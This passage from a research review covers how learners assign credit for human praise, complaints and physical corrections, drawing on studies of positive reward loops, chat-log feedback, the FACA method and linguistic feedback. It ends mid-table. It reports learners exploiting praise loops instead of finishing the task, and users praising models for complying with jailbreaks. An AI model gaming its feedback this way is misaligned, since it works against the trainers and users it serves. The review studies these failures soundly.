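With γ = 0.7, that comes to about 0.4, so Fido goes in for his one biscuit. With γ = 0.9, it is about 2.1, so he paces. With γ = 0.99, it is about 24.6, and the owner would have to offer about 25 biscuits at the door to get him inside.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) checked whether real trainers create such loops. They had reason to suspect it from earlier experiments, in which 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the trainers gave more praise than criticism even though their Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

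Knox and Stone took reward models from 19 people who had trained the Mountain Car agent and gave them to learners with different discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The learners collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task. But these trainers had taught a learner that didn't plan ahead, and they might have taught a far-sighted one differently.

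In a second experiment, new trainers therefore taught a simulated robot that was already using the discount factor under test. The robot had to find water in a grid of 30 squares. Success fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive cycle. Trainers adapted to some extent. When γ was 0.99 or 1, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.

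One remedy is to change what happens at the goal. Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with a robot that treated reaching the water as a move back to the start, with more praise to earn on the next trip. The robot then performed similarly with all the discount factors below 1. In Fido's case, this helps because walking the whole path again and again earns him a full biscuit per step, while pacing earns him an average of a quarter of a biscuit per step.

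The remedy may be harder to apply to large problems, where a learner can't keep recalculating the value of every situation. Knox and Stone tried an algorithm that concentrates on situations close to the current one. It took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the algorithm that updated every situation. They suspect that praise made familiar squares look better than squares the robot had not yet considered, so it kept returning to the familiar ones.

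### Praise as a message

Ho and colleagues used these cycles to find out how people expect a learner to interpret their feedback. If people see praise as an incentive, they should avoid creating a loop that earns the learner more praise than criticism, or remove it once the learner starts exploiting it. They have no reason to do either if they see praise as a message about which actions are right.

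In the first experiment, 39 people judged single steps by 24 different dogs on a grid with a path, a garden and a house. Ho and colleagues also asked them what mixtures of treats and punishments a dog would accept, and used each person's answers to decide whether a loop of steps was profitable for the dog. Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one profitable loop. A six-step walk along the path and back through the garden earned an average total of 1.20, on a scale where one step could earn at most 1.

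About 15 participants rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the message reading predicts. Another 16 mostly rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. A learner could also misread this kind of praise, by taking approval of the dog's location as approval of its direction.

Other participants taught a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, regardless of their feedback. Their praise for the steps along the path declined, but after seven perfect days it still averaged roughly 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. People's feedback therefore appears to mix a verdict on the action, which alone wouldn't have declined, with the action's advantage over the dog's usual behaviour, which alone would have reached zero.

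A trainer who compares an action with the dog's usual standard has to know that standard. Participants judged the dog's ability well, and their ratings had an average correlation of about 0.95 with its true ability. They were much less accurate about its daily improvement, where the correlation was about 0.44.

In the most direct test, 180 people trained simulated dogs that actually learned from their feedback. Four of the learning algorithms were designed to maximise reward, and two treated feedback as evidence about which actions the teacher wanted. Dogs of both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as evidence consistently went into the house. The others stayed outside and collected praise. Participants didn't reduce their praise for steps along the path when a dog exploited it, and they gave slightly more to the algorithms that were best at exploiting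 it.

*Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, a later experiment with a more complex set of choices, also found that teachers tend to use feedback as communication.

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, reported a result that seems to point the other way. The dog in their study started next to its door, and trainers had to teach it to head for the door from each of four tiles. They first had to drive it away from the door, then teach it to go back.

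| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Reward learner, γ = 0 | 47–51% |
| Reward learner, γ = 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Learners that treat feedback as a signal about the action | 26–33% |

The winner was a reward learner, but with γ = 0 it doesn't plan ahead for future reward. It prefers the action with the better recent feedback. One of the signal learners worked the same way, except that it averaged all the feedback it had received for an action, while the winner gave 90% of the weight to the latest piece. Trainers had to reverse their own teaching in this task, so forgetting old feedback quickly was probably an advantage. The experiment counts against planning far ahead for praise and suggests that a learner should be ready to discard old praise.

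### Which algorithm fails under which kind of feedback

If designers can't know which kind of feedback a trainer will give, they would like an algorithm that works with all of them. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) compared four algorithms on idealised versions of the three kinds. Reward feedback is the immediate payoff of an action. Policy feedback is 1 if the action matches the trainer's intended policy and 0 otherwise. Advantage feedback follows the formula above.

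| Algorithm | Reward feedback | Policy feedback | Advantage feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Fails, because it takes the best immediate payoff | Works if it explores enough | Uncertain, and had difficulty in simulation |
| Q-learning, which estimates long-term reward | Works | Works | Worked in simulation, without a proof |
| COACH | Can settle on a poor policy | Can settle on a poor policy | Should work |
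| E-COACH | Converges | Converges | Converges |

COACH can choose the worse action because it ignores the discount factor, γ. Shah and colleagues describe an example in which going left yields a total reward of about 14, but only 4 of it immediately, while going right yields 10 immediately. Right is the better choice when γ is below 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ once for every step since the episode began. They prove that it improves the policy until it reaches a local optimum or a saddle point, a flat spot where learning can stall.

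According to the table, Q-learning works with policy feedback, yet the reward maximisers in Ho and colleagues' experiments failed with very similar feedback. The results differ partly because the proof assumes a task that never ends. In such a task, a learner that always acts correctly earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and every wrong action removes a term.

That reasoning assumes that the task doesn't end at the house. If it does, Fido gets 1 for going in. If he steps back first, he gets 0, then 1 for returning and 1 for going in, a discounted total of γ + γ². This is more than 1 whenever γ is above about 0.62, so the detour earns more reward even though the trainer never praised a wrong step. E-COACH's guarantee for policy feedback relies on the same assumption.

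### What still favours plain reward

When treating feedback as plain reward works, a learner that plans ahead can learn the goal as well as the route. Knox and Stone took robots that had learned to reach the water and started them from each of ten squares off the usual path. Of the 19 robots with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten squares. When the researchers blocked the usual path, 9 of those 19 found another way, but no robot with a discount factor below 0.9 did. A learner that knows only which steps the trainer approved of has no guidance when those steps are no longer possible.

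The approach has also worked outside grid worlds. MacGlashan and colleagues cite a prosthetic arm and an agent in an online chat room that learned by treating human feedback as reward. Both discounted future reward heavily, though. The chat agent used a discount factor of γ = 0.7. The arm used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value. The chat-room researchers also had trouble with feedback that dwindled over time.

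Classical theory guarantees that designers can add certain extra rewards to a task without changing which policy is best, but only if those rewards follow a fixed rule. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that human feedback shifts during training, and that researchers still don't know how fast a reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

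The trainer's method matters as well. Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher who gave a large reward for entering the house from the path, punished walking backwards or into the garden, and gave nothing for the steps in between. This method worked with all six algorithms they tested, both those that maximised reward and those that treated rewards and punishments as a message. The human participants chose their own ways of teaching, so the experiments don't show whether people could follow this method if asked.

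## Finding which part of a conversation a reaction refers to

A chat user may be reacting to a message from much earlier. The time between messages is little help in finding it, since people may reply after ten seconds or a few hours. The wording is better evidence. For example, anyone who has followed the conversation can probably tell what "No, I meant the second table" refers to.

### How people accept and repair each other's messages

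People in conversation keep checking that they understand each other. Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue in *Contributing to Discourse* that speakers try to establish, for each utterance, a shared belief that the listener has understood it "well enough for current purposes". Clark and Brennan (1991) call this process *grounding* in *Grounding in communication*. In one of their examples, Alan says "my dogs" to mean his feet, and he and his listener both have to end up believing that this is what he means.

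Much of this checking happens in the next turn. The listener can accept an utterance by answering it or moving on, start a *repair* by questioning or correcting it, or ignore it. Exchanges can also nest inside one another. Suppose Ana asks Ben for a lift, Ben asks where to, Ana says the airport, and Ben says no. His "no" answers the request for a lift, but someone who matched every reply with the message just before it would think he was disputing the destination.

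Sometimes a speaker is correcting their own words. *Third Turn Repair*, a study in conversation analysis, describes a pattern in which one person says something, the other responds as if nothing is wrong, perhaps only with "mm hmm", and the first person then corrects the original remark. Chat users do this when they write "sorry, I meant euros". The assistant correctly answered the question it received, and a learning system that records the message as a complaint will penalise that answer.

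In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found that 18% of users' messages to language models corrected a misunderstanding and another 5% rephrased an earlier request. In conversations where a person played the assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%, though the tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. One cause may be that the language models asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, which left users to discover misunderstandings afterwards. The models also supplied more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, and a longer answer has more parts that a reaction could be about.

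Two other findings from these logs show why it can be hard to tell what a reaction refers to. The chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding was 0.12 overall but 0.30 just after another such message, so several complaints in a row may be about one fault that the assistant has failed to fix. Users also give up and start again in a new session. Among users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began by repairing or rewording a request from the previous half hour. The reaction is then in a different conversation from what it refers to, so a system that reads one conversation at a time can't connect them.

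### Five kinds of feedback in chat logs

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend sorted the feedback that users give without being asked. One of them read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. After they removed chats that were offensive or not in English, 223 remained, and 77 of those contained feedback.

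| Kind of feedback | Example | Cases | What it reveals about the referent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The user makes the same request in other words | 37 | The answer missed the request somehow |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted…" | 18 | What was wrong, and often where |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 | That something was wrong |
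| Asking for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 | That something was missing or unclear |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 | Usually nothing beyond approval |

Users rarely praise a model, perhaps because correcting it may get them a better answer, while thanking it gets them nothing more. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to search the whole collection, they extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 negative ones for each positive one. The extraction was rough. In the conversations they had labelled by hand, 58 of the 134 passages the model flagged as feedback were right.

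Researchers don't agree on which messages express dissatisfaction. Shaikh and colleagues treat "Can you make it longer?" as a follow-up, a sign that the user has understood the answer and is building on it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives "Could you provide more details?" as an example of dissatisfaction. Only a system trained with the second definition would learn to avoid the short answer.

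In the taxonomy, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also define feedback as a part of the user's message that refers to a part of the model's *last* response. A complaint about an earlier answer therefore either doesn't count as feedback or gets attached to the wrong answer.

### Labelling every message

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used the same five categories but labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Seventy-five came from LMSYS, where many people test chatbots against each other, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs.

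In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Other counts are lower. When Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify messages from the full WildChat collection, it labelled a little under half of all follow-up messages as reacting to an answer or repeating the request. Both studies found that feedback dominates the later part of long conversations, when there are also the most earlier answers it could refer to.

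People can do this task reasonably well. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half the conversations. Their agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which of the six labels applied, including "no feedback".

GPT-4o-mini did much worse. When it labeled whole conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of the messages that did. It found 69% on short extracts whose last message always contained feedback. These figures measure only whether it detected feedback. Liu and colleagues did not try to identify which message the feedback referred to. They treated all feedback as being about the most recent response, which they list as a limitation, since users sometimes want to revise earlier answers.

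Some messages contain two reactions. One user in the logs praised an answer and, in the same sentence, asked the model to continue from step 17. Only 5 of the labelled messages fell into more than one category, and the researchers gave each of those a single label.

### Praise that rewards a jailbreak

Praise is a less safe signal to learn from than it looks. Liu and colleagues examined the requests that led to praise and found that, in LMSYS, they were on average of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. Many were *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and users praised the model for complying. In both collections, requests that led to praise also had slightly higher automatic toxicity scores.

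WildChat showed the opposite pattern for quality, with praise following the best-written requests. The severity of the problem therefore depends on who is using the system and why.

Some of this praise is meant to influence the model's next message rather than judge its last one. Liu and colleagues observe that users gave positive feedback to encourage models to carry out harmful tasks. A learner that assumes praise like "Great, you're doing really well" always refers to an earlier message will misread it in such cases. A thumbs-up button attached to one message would show which message the user meant, but it would still record approval of a harmful answer.

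### Whether the content of a complaint helps

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a model learns more from what a complaint says than from the fact that someone complained. For each answer that had drawn negative feedback, GPT-4o-mini wrote two replacements, one based only on the original request and the other based also on the rejected answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 replacements of each type and tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 hand-written questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

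| Model and source of the complaints | MT-Bench, complaint unseen → seen | WildBench, complaint unseen → seen |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.65 → 24.47 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 27.97 → 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 48.97 → 41.47 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.66 → 31.80 |

Using the complaint helped on MT-Bench in three of four cases and hurt on WildBench in every case. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely. That would be a kind of misattribution, since a user who asks for a plot and then for a label on the y-axis may be expressing a new wish rather than criticizing the plot.

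A reward model also compared the two replacements directly. It preferred the one informed by the complaint 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, and 19% when it didn't.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the evaluation was at fault. To know for certain what each complaint was about, they introduced the errors themselves. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions and had another model corrupt each one in four ways: swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or a software library, or reversing a logical condition. For example, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete all accounts. Two models then tried to improve the corrupted answers, with and without a simulated complaint that explained the problem.

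| Model improving the answers | Planted errors fixed, without → with feedback | Real complaints resolved, without → with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% → 95.6% | 70% → 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% → 77.9% | 26% → 53% |

The last column comes from real conversations, excluding complaints that reflected only one user's tastes. It is weaker evidence because no one knew the right fix in advance. When people checked whether an answer had dealt with the complaint, kappa was only 0.24 on this data, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors.

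Then Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which version was better. They looked only at cases where the version written with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not, so there was a right answer. The judge chose correctly 54.6% of the time for the planted errors in Gemini 3 Flash's versions, but only 34% of the time for the real complaints. The same judge had picked the original over its corrupted copy more than 96% of the time, when the error was the only difference between them. It often missed the error when both answers had been through a rewrite that also changed their style.

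Less informative complaints helped too, but the gains were larger when the complaint identified the problem. Telling Gemini 3 Flash only that the answer was wrong raised the rate of fixes by 3.4 percentage points, telling it what the problem was raised the rate by 6.3, and telling it how to fix the problem raised it by 9.3. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were 10.3, 16.7 and 31.6 points.

Liu and colleagues showed that training on complaints, with each complaint attached to the latest answer, gives unreliable results. The 2026 experiments showed that complaints contain information models can use to fix errors, and that automatic judges can miss the improvement. Such misses may explain the poor results in Liu and colleagues' direct comparisons. They explain the WildBench losses less well, because there the judge was scoring answers to new questions, not looking for one planted error.

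Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train any models. They improved individual answers and expect the benefit to carry over to training. Because they always supplied the complaint with the answer it was about, their experiments can't show what happens when a system picks the wrong answer to fix.

### Learning from the user's next message

Other researchers have had better results from training on conversations. Jin and colleagues took users' messages from WildChat and had Llama-3.1-8B regenerate the assistant's replies. When a user tried again with feedback, the researchers had the model use that feedback to rewrite its previous answer, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. This model won 52.0% of comparisons against ChatGPT's original answers, while a model trained on rewrites made without the feedback won 46.3%. The judge was another language model, which also saw each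 user's past conversations.

Most of the gain depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, and removed low-quality examples. Without the filtering, the improvement over the starting model fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The filtering presumably removed many misread messages, but if reward models have the same blind spot that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in judges, it may also have removed some genuine fixes.

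In a separate mathematics test, simulated users told the model which step of a solution looked wrong, without saying how to correct it. Training on 10,000 faulty solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users had correctness labels from human annotators, so their feedback identified the faulty step explicitly and reliably. Jin and colleagues did not run a version in which users said only that something was wrong, so they did not measure how much naming the step helped.

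Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the labels and the rewriting. Their method asks how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer if it had known what the user would say next. Write *x* for the conversation so far, yᵢ for the *i*-th token of the answer and *o* for the user's next message. Each token gets the credit:

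Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

In one example, a user wants a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, the model outputs "yes" and an extra sentence, and the user objects to the extra words. Suppose the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.90 originally and gives it 0.95 with the objection in its context. The credit for "yes" is then about +0.05, so training barely changes how likely the model is to give this correct answer. If the probability of the first extra token drops from 0.50 to 0.05, its credit is about −2.3, and training makes that token much less likely.

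The formula also deals sensibly with many messages that aren't feedback. If the user asks for an email and then asks for the product of 27 and 4, the second request hardly changes how the model would have written the email, so the credit is close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this on a set of chosen examples, but they don't measure how often the formula fails. A change of topic occasionally produced slight positive credit.

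The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that another team had selected for containing feedback. The model improved on all five measures, for instance from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller, and the score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. They warn that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model, so praise for a jailbreak would still teach the model the wrong thing.

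Both teams pair each message with the answer just before it. Kleine Buening and colleagues assign credit to small parts of that answer, but their method never links a complaint about an earlier answer to that answer.

### Crediting stretches of work between user messages

An agent may look up an account, change a booking and write a summary between two user messages. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, developed Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA) to divide credit among the stretches of work between user messages. They train customer-service agents with a simulated user, a language model told what the customer wants.

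1. The agent attempts the same task several times, eight in the case of the smaller model. After each conversation, a program checks the final state of the database or simulated world and awards R = 1 for success or R = 0 for failure.
2. FACA compares each result with the others in the group: A_outcome = (R − mean of R) / standard deviation of R. The group's average stands in for what the policy would normally achieve. Every token the agent wrote in that conversation gets the same value.
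3. It cuts each conversation into *segments*. A segment contains everything the agent did between one user message and the next, including its use of tools.
4. The simulated user labels each of its own messages, and FACA turns the label into a score, *f*, for the segment just before it. The agent sees the message but not the label.
5. FACA compares that score with the scores at the same position in the other conversations: A_reaction = (f − mean of f) / standard deviation of f. If all the scores are the same, the value is zero.
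6. It adds the two: A = A_outcome + λ · A_reaction, with λ = 0.5 in the main experiments.

| Score | What the simulated user was doing |
|---|---|
| +1 | Confirming a proposal, giving information the agent had asked for, or ending the conversation satisfied |
| 0 | Being vague, or giving a label the program couldn't read |
| −1 | Asking for clarification, challenging a proposal, or changing its mind |

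The control agents used the same simulated user and training data, but learned only from the final result. Across nine sets of test tasks, FACA raised the average success rate from 34.66% to 40.57% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.51% to 52.73% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues trained each version three times, and FACA scored higher in every matched pair.

Most of the gain came from two sets of telephone-support tasks. On one of them, the larger model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6%. Across the other seven sets, the larger model averaged 43.7% without FACA and 44.0% with it, while the smaller model averaged 35.9% without it and 38.6% with it. Success rates fell on some retail tasks.

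To explain this pattern, Zhao and colleagues propose that reactions help where users can see the consequences of what the agent just did, and that long conversations alone are not enough. In telephone support, the user changes a setting on the phone and reports what happened, so the next message often shows whether the last instruction worked. A customer waiting for a refund may not know whether the agent is processing it correctly.

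They also tested whether the match between reactions and segments matters, using a single training run of the smaller model for each condition.

| How FACA used the reactions | Average success |
|---|---|
| Credited to the segment just before | 39.37% |
| Not used | 34.70% |
| Shifted by one segment | 33.92% |
| Positive and negative scores randomised | 32.66% |
| Positive and negative scores reversed | 15.08% |

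Shifting the reactions by one segment erased the entire gain, even though the feedback and the conversations were the same. Reversing the scores did far more damage than randomising them, as one would expect from a consistent error. Each row comes from a single run, and some banking tasks in the shifted version were unfinished and counted as failures, though agents of this size succeeded on only about 3% of banking tasks anyway.

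The shift test shows that reactions in these conversations were, on the whole, informative about the segment just before them, but not that every reaction was. Zhao and colleagues describe pairing each reaction with that segment as an assumption built into the method, and FACA never applies a reaction to an earlier segment.

Evidence from other systems is mixed on whether to credit turns separately. *UserRL* (2025), which trained agents in eight simulated environments, found that scoring the whole conversation worked better than distinguishing finely between turns. *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models* (Lin, Lubis and colleagues, 2025) had a language model criticise conversations and used the criticism to rewrite the agent's instructions, without changing its weights. On a task of writing database queries, average accuracy rose from 0.333 to 0.388 with comments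 on the whole conversation, and to 0.408 with comments on each turn. FACA bases most of the credit on the final result, which may explain how it benefits from reactions without relying on them too much.

### What the simulated user knows

FACA's labels are much better than anything a real user supplies. The simulated user knows the customer's full goal and is instructed to confirm the right action and challenge a wrong proposal, so its private label contains both a judgement of the agent's work and a description of the message. A system for real users would have to infer the label from the text, which Liu and colleagues' results suggest is hard. Zhao and colleagues leave real users to future work.

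The scores can also be wrong when the labels are right. The agent gets a −1 when a customer challenges a correct refusal, and a +1 when a customer gives information the agent requested, even if it had no need to ask. That +1 could teach the agent to ask pointless questions, much as Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. This doesn't seem to have happened here, since in a run where the researchers logged every segment, answers to the agent's questions made up about 36% of reactions at both the start and the end of training.

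### A complaint about turn two that arrives after turn four

Suppose a traveller has to be at a conference in Lisbon by 3 March and asks an assistant to arrange the trip. Each row of the table shows one segment of the assistant's work, followed by the reaction to it.

| Turn | What the assistant did | How the traveller reacted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked for the arrival date | Gave it | +1 |
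| 2 | Booked a flight that lands on 4 March, then asked where to look for a hotel | Named a district | +1 |
| 3 | Found a hotel and asked whether to book it | Agreed | +1 |
| 4 | Booked the hotel and sent the full itinerary | Complained that the flight lands a day late | −1 |
| 5 | Changed the flight | Thanked the assistant and left | +1 |

The complaint is about turn 2. The traveller moved on at the time, which in most conversations would count as acceptance, but they couldn't have accepted a date they hadn't seen. They discovered the mistake only when the itinerary arrived.

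We can apply FACA by treating this conversation as one of eight attempts. Four succeeded, including this one, so each of its turns starts with an outcome advantage of +1. At turn 2, six of the eight travellers reacted positively and two objected. At turn 4, only this traveller complained. At the other turns, all eight reactions were positive, so they add nothing to the advantage.

| What the assistant did | Complaint credited to turn 4 | Complaint credited to turn 2 |
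|---|---|---|
| Booked the late flight | 1 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 1.29 | 1 − 0.5 × 1.29 = 0.35 |
| Sent the itinerary | 1 − 0.5 × 2.65 = −0.32 | 1 |

In the middle column, booking the wrong flight gets the most credit, and training discourages only the itinerary, which let the traveller catch the mistake. The last column assigns the complaint to turn 2 and leaves turn 4 out of the comparison because it then has no reaction of its own. The booking still gets some credit because the trip eventually worked out, but less than any other turn.

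An assistant trained on many conversations like this could learn to stop sending itineraries. Fewer travellers would notice mistakes in time to complain, so the reaction scores would rise. FACA limits the damage by checking the final result, since a trip with an uncorrected late flight fails. A system that learned only from reactions would lack this check.

The system has to leave a doubtful complaint out or move it to another turn, because scoring it as neutral doesn't solve the problem. If the seven other conversations score +1 at turn 4 and this one scores 0, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation still gives this one −2.65, the same result as a score of −1.

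Moving the blame to the booking requires searching the conversation for what the complaint mentions, in this case the flight. Kleine Buening and colleagues' formula might help, because it can be computed for any earlier answer as well as the latest one. Given the complaint, the model should assign a much lower probability to the late booking and about the same probability as before to the question about the hotel. The researchers haven't reported trying this. If the formula were applied only to the itinerary, it would probably assign most of the blame to the line with the wrong arrival date. That is fairer than blaming the whole itinerary, but it would leave the decision to book the flight uncorrected.

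## Turning a remark or a physical correction into rewards on features

A robot arm that carries a cup to a table moves at a certain speed and height, passes near some objects and holds the cup at an angle. Praise for the movement could be about any of these.

A common approach is to describe behaviour by its features and estimate how much the person values each one:

reward = w₁ · f₁(τ) + w₂ · f₂(τ) + …

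Each *f* is a feature of the trajectory τ, and its weight *w* is how much the person values one unit of that feature. Weights are useful because they carry over to new situations. If someone pushes a robot's arm down towards one table and the robot learns to value staying low, it will also stay low over the next table. Mistakes carry over too, so a robot that credits the wrong feature will act on the error wherever that feature appears.

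### Splitting a remark into sentiment and target

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) estimate the weights from whatever people choose to say. Their method splits each remark into a *sentiment*, a number for how approving the remark is, and a *target*, the features the remark is about. The target depends on the form of the remark.

| Form | Example | Target |
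|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Good job" | All the features of what the learner just did |
| Imperative | "You should have gone left" | The features of the action the learner should have taken |
| Descriptive | "Yellow is bad" | The feature that the remark names |

The method then assumes that the sentiment is roughly the total value of the target:

s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + noise

Here *s* is the sentiment and each *f* is the amount of a feature in the target. Finding weights that fit such an equation is linear regression. The learner starts with every weight at zero, give or take a variance *v*, and the noise has variance σ². After the first remark, its best estimate of each weight is:

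wᵢ = v · s · fᵢ / (v · Σf² + σ²)

Suppose a robot collects two pink squares and one blue circle, the teacher reacts with a sentiment of +10, and both variances are 25.

| Remark | Target | Estimate for pink squares | Estimate for blue circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good job" | 2 pink squares, 1 blue circle | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| "Pink squares are good" | Pink squares | 5 | 0 |

After "good job", the blue circle has gained value that nobody gave it. The teacher may have been pleased with the pink squares and wished the robot had left the circle alone. (Sumers and colleagues used a noise variance of 0.5 and scaled each target to add up to 1. With those settings, the estimates after "good job" would be 11.6 and 5.8, so the circle would still get half as much credit as the squares.)

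Repeating the praise doesn't help if the robot keeps collecting the same three objects. The estimates approach 4 for a square and 2 for a circle, which fit the praise exactly because two squares and one circle then add up to 10. The learner becomes more certain of the total but learns nothing more about how to divide it between squares and circles. Features that always occur together cause the same problem when people compare two answers.

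A more specific remark can undo the error. If the teacher follows the first "good job" with "blue circles are bad", scored as a sentiment of −10, the estimate for blue circles falls from 1.67 to −3.64. The estimate for pink squares rises from 3.33 to 5.45, although the teacher didn't mention them, because they now account for more of the earlier praise.

### What teachers said, and what the learners made of it

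Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs of people play a game to see how people teach when nobody restricts their language. One player steered a robot for eight seconds and collected coloured shapes without knowing their values. The other could see the values and sent chat messages afterwards. Each pair played ten levels.

Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of the episodes, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%, with some episodes containing more than one form. Teachers tended to describe the valuable objects first and switch to praise as the learner improved, so evaluative feedback, the least specific form, often came after the learner had learned much of what it needed. Imperatives were probably rare because naming a good colour was easier than describing a route.

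The researchers then built three artificial learners. The *literal* learner applies the regression, using lists of colour and shape words to find the target. The *pragmatic* learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. When a teacher names something without giving an opinion, as in "pink circles", the learner counts it as approval. After each remark, it also lowers its estimates for every feature outside the target, assuming that teachers mention what matters. The third learner is a small neural network that predicts the weights directly from the words and the collected objects.

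Another 148 people each taught one of these learners live. The scores are percentages of the best possible result, averaged over the ten levels.

| Learner | Score with live teachers |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human, from the original game | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner did almost as well as the human learners, even though only the humans saw their scores after each level. It also outperformed the literal learner, which shows that teachers communicate a good deal by what they leave out. But its rule about unmentioned features would not correct the mistake about the blue circle after "good job", because the circle is part of the target.

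Sumers and colleagues also trained the learners on one form of feedback at a time, drawing remarks at random from the original games and testing on 100 new levels. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2 with descriptive feedback, 50.4 with evaluative feedback and 31.7 with imperative feedback. The literal learner scored only 40.6 with descriptive feedback, so the pragmatic learner's two added assumptions helped a lot with that form. The neural network handled praise and positive descriptions sensibly but made mistakes on negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

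The target was unusually easy to find in the game because there were only nine kinds of object, all with familiar names, and every imperative referred to one of four corners. A household robot would need a much better way to work out what "over there" or "the fragile one" means.

A speaker's situation also affects what their words reveal. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) give the example of an expert teaching someone to gather mushrooms. The instruction "Pick the spotted red one" is useful only while that mushroom is in front of them, whereas the description "green ones are good" applies on every later trip. In their simulations, the learner earned more reward from instructions when it had only one or two choices to make, and more from descriptions when it had to act alone for longer.

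How much a learner should infer from a remark depends on the speaker's purpose. An expert helping with one patch may mention blue mushrooms only because some are growing there. If the expert is preparing the learner to go alone, the same words suggest that blue matters more than most features. The 2022 paper describes a listener that estimates the speaker's purpose and values together. In an experiment with human speakers, this listener recovered their values well.

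### A push that lowers a cup and also tilts it

People can also correct a robot by taking hold of it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat a push as evidence about the weights:

1. The robot plans the path that earns the most reward under its current weights.
2. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It assumes that the person wanted the new path.
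3. It compares the features of the two paths and updates the weights: w ← w + α · [f(τ_wanted) − f(τ_planned)], where α is the learning rate.
4. It plans the rest of the movement again with the new weights.

Most robots that work near people give way when someone pushes them and then return to their original path. In a study with ten people, participants used much less force and time on corrections when the robot learned from their pushes.

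The update in step 3 credits every feature that the push changed, including those the person changed by accident. It is hard to change just one feature when pushing an arm with seven joints, so a push meant to lower a cup often tilts it too.

Say the robot gives no weight to staying near the table and a weight of 0.5 to keeping the cup upright. A downward push raises nearness to the table by 0.4 and lowers uprightness by 0.15. With α = 1, the robot could update its weights in two ways.

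| | Weight on staying near the table | Weight on keeping the cup upright |
|---|---|---|
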